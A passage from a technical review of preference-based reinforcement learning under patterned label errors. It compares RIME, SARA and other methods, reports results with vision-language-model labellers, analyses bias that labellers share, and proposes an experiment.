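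At an error rate of 10 percent, patterned errors gave a lower average return than uniform ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. The 24 comparisons include an eighth, adversarial type, which uses the true labels to choose errors that RIME is likely to miss. The three mixtures gave a lower average return than uniform errors in all nine of their comparisons at that rate.

These counts make the result look more certain than it is. All eight types on a robot are compared with the same five uniform runs, so one lucky set of runs could decide all eight comparisons. Many of the differences at 10 percent are also smaller than the standard deviations. For the mixture with movements, the experimenters tried several values of $\alpha$ and kept the "optimum" for each robot and error rate. If "optimum" meant the most damaging value, this choice helped make the mixture look hard.

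### Close in quality and close in prediction

Suppose the gaps in quality between paired clips follow a bell curve. Flipping a random 40 percent of the labels cuts the average advantage of labelled winners over labelled losers to 20 percent of its true size. Flipping the 40 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps cuts it only to 74 percent. People who guess on those pairs do less damage than that, because about half of their guesses are right.

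Close *predicted* rewards are different, because the reward model may not yet have learned what distinguishes the clips. For example, one clip may show a robot running and the other a robot stumbling. A correct label would help the model learn this important difference, but this error type reverses the label on every pair with close predicted rewards. The set of wrongly labelled pairs also changes as the model changes.

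RIME's filter helps little here, because it cannot separate correct labels from wrong ones when the predicted gap is small. The model then learns from the wrong labels, so correct labels about similar behaviour contradict its predictions, and the filter may discard or reverse the correct labels instead. This would explain the returns near zero on HalfCheetah, though the study did not track which labels the filter rejected.

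Labelling errors can also do harm when they fall on similar trajectories. Li, Kethireddy and Das also tested three robot-arm tasks. On the hammer task, with 10 percent of labels wrong, RIME's return was 1,378 when the errors fell on trajectories close in raw distance and 4,058 when they were uniform. This is probably because a few millimetres determine whether the gripper holds the hammer, so two trajectories with nearly identical numbers can have very different rewards.

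On the arm tasks, errors on pairs with large differences in movement often did less harm than uniform errors. With 40 percent of labels wrong on the button-pressing task, the return was 2,907 with these errors and 1,238 with uniform ones. Such pairs may differ so plainly that the model's predictions soon contradict the wrong labels, which is the situation RIME was designed for.

### Does filtering still help?

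Li, Kethireddy and Das also tested three methods with no filter: PEBBLE; RUNE, which rewards the agent for exploring where its reward models disagree; and SURF, which adds labels generated by its own reward model. On HalfCheetah with 40 percent errors, PEBBLE scored 280 and RUNE scored 240 under the same mixture that reduced RIME's score to 0.04. RIME scored slightly higher than both under uniform errors at the same rate.

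The paper reports that RIME was not the best of the four methods in 94 percent of cases on HalfCheetah, 63 percent on Walker and 56 percent on Quadruped. RIME does better than this in the paper's tables of final returns. Apart from uniform and adversarial noise, the tables cover 28 combinations of error type and rate for each robot. RIME fell short of the best return in 24 of them on HalfCheetah, 13 on Walker and 8 on Quadruped. If the four methods were equally good, each would fall short in about 21. RIME's filter therefore still seems useful on Walker and Quadruped, but on HalfCheetah it can turn a moderate loss into a complete failure.

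Knowing the pattern of errors helped in a further test on Walker. The method was designed around the fact that errors fell on similar trajectories, so it trained only on the least similar pairs. When it was also given the error rate, which let it discard the right share of pairs, it consistently beat RIME. Without the rate, keeping the least similar half of the pairs still helped when 30 or 40 percent of labels were wrong. With real labellers, the pattern isn't known in advance, so a method would have to infer it.

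*When Human Preferences Flip* attempts this for chatbots. It estimates each pair's flip probability from the length of the answers, how predictable their text is and the learned reward gap. Swapping the two answers doesn't change these features, so the model can capture a higher error rate on long answers but not a bias towards the longer answer. Capturing that bias would require a higher flip probability when the shorter answer is better.

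### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, can label preferences in place of a human. Li, Kethireddy and Das used three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of still images from CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, and from a soccer task, where a robot arm moves a ball into a goal. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on labels with uniform errors at the same rate as the models' errors. Returns closer to zero are better on CartPole, and higher returns are better on soccer.

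| Task and model size | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model mislabelled almost half the pairs on CartPole, yet an agent trained on the resulting reward still learned the task. Most of the errors were on pairs of images where the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so the reward could separate an upright pole from a falling one. When errors were equally likely on every pair, the same error rate left almost no information in the labels.

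Training failed on the soccer task with every model's labels. Some of the labelling errors were on clear cases. In one example, the model described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal.

The larger models had only one run each, so their results are weak evidence. Single runs can be erratic. In the uniform column for soccer, the return was 362 with 35.6 percent of labels wrong but 3 with 29.6 percent wrong. On CartPole, the two larger models' labels gave worse returns than labels with uniform errors, either by chance or because even a few patterned errors can hurt.

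Accuracy also varies greatly between tasks. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 image pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeded 70 percent on every task, while some small open models reached 85 or 90 percent on particular tasks but were not reliable across tasks. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but some errors have causes outside the model. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that a fixed camera can hide the information needed for a correct label, and that a pair has no clear answer when one image shows better control of the object and the other shows the object closer to the goal.

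Remedies designed for uniform noise do not work well for labellers whose errors follow a pattern. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which asks for ratings instead of comparisons, found label smoothing ineffective. It suggests that the error rate was too hard to estimate, and uses absolute error as the loss instead.

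### Mistakes that labellers share

Suppose every labeller somewhat overrates a showy gait, with high steps and a bouncing torso. Rajaram and colleagues argue that wrongly preferred segments barely affect SARA because they share little with the rest of the preferred set. That argument fails here because many of the other preferred segments are showy too, so the similarity reward is higher for showy gaits.

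Suppose quality and showiness vary independently, each on the same bell curve, and everyone judges by quality plus 0.73 times showiness. Twenty percent of the labels then contradict the true order of quality. In the illustration where a plain average represents the preferred set, that average points 36 degrees away from quality, towards showiness. Uniform flips at the same rate would leave its direction unchanged, given enough labels. When everyone shares the same mistake, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

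A majority of careful labellers does not necessarily correct the error. If 30 percent of labellers judge only by showiness and the rest judge only by quality, 15 percent of all labels are wrong and the average tilts 23 degrees towards showiness. The careful labellers choose the showier clip half the time, so their labels do not cancel the others' preference for showiness.

A Bradley-Terry model has no advantage when labelling errors follow a pattern. If all labellers make the same mistake, their labels fit one scoring rule, and the model learns that rule. A filter then finds no contradictions to remove, and if a few people judged correctly, it may discard their labels instead. The theory behind classifiers that drop the pairings does not cover this case either, because Sun and colleagues assume that labellers pick the better item at least half the time at every size of reward gap. Labellers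 who share a taste for showy items can pick the worse item most of the time when it is much showier.

Luo and colleagues tested a reliability-weighted filtering method on simulated preferences with a linear reward. They flipped 10 to 40 percent of the labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Under random flips, the ordinary fit and their method both missed the true direction by about 22 degrees on average. Under feature-dependent flips, the ordinary fit missed by 34 degrees and their method by 32, compared with 9 degrees for a fit to the correct labels. They explain that when wrong labels consistently follow a second direction, the initial fit moves towards it, and a method that starts from that fit stays nearby.

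The closest evidence for SARA is its Reacher experiment, in which the encoder learned a rule that nobody had stated. This is useful when the rule is intended, but the method has no way to distinguish an intended rule from a mistake that labellers share, so SARA would probably learn both.

Agreement between labellers is also weak protection against patterned errors. *JABER* (2026), a method for combining human and AI judgements, recognises that either correct labels or a shared bias could explain agreement. AI judges that share training data or prompts can make the same errors, so ten matching answers from them may be much weaker evidence than ten from independent judges.

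Correcting a shared mistake therefore requires information from outside the labels. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses learned preferences only for potential-based shaping, added to a true reward for opening a door. The agent learned to open the door even when every preference label was wrong, because this shaping cannot change which policy is best. This only works with a reliable reward for success, which many users of preference learning do not have.

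### An experiment that would test SARA

A search found no test of SARA under feature-dependent or shared errors. The existing test bed could run one with few changes. An experimenter could label the segments with a script, so that every error is known, and create several versions of the labels with the same total error rate. The first version would flip labels uniformly at random. The second would flip labels on the pairs with the smallest true gaps. The third would add a bonus for a harmless but visible trait, such as torso bounce, large enough to make 20 percent of the labels wrong. In the fourth, only some of the simulated labellers would apply that bonus.

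Errors on pairs with close predicted rewards need more care to simulate, because the predictions depend on the model being trained. If each method's own model determined which pairs were mislabelled, the methods would be trained on different labels. A separate reference model, partly trained on correct labels, could be used to select the same pairs for every method.

SARA, the Preference Transformer, a version with RIME's thresholds and a plain classifier would then train on the same labels. The most informative measure would be how often each reward ranks new pairs correctly when the better clip bounces less. Average accuracy could hide the problem, since in many pairs the better clip is also the bouncier one. The experimenter should also measure how much the trained robots bounce, using datasets such as hopper-medium-replay where the reward affects the policy.

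If the reasoning above is right, SARA should handle errors on near-ties easily but lose most of its lead over the Preference Transformer under the shared bonus. It could even do worse, if the encoder can separate the two sets more easily by bounce than by quality. If SARA kept its lead when all the labellers shared the mistake, something other than consensus would have to explain it, such as a bounded reward that limits how far the policy can pursue the wrong trait.
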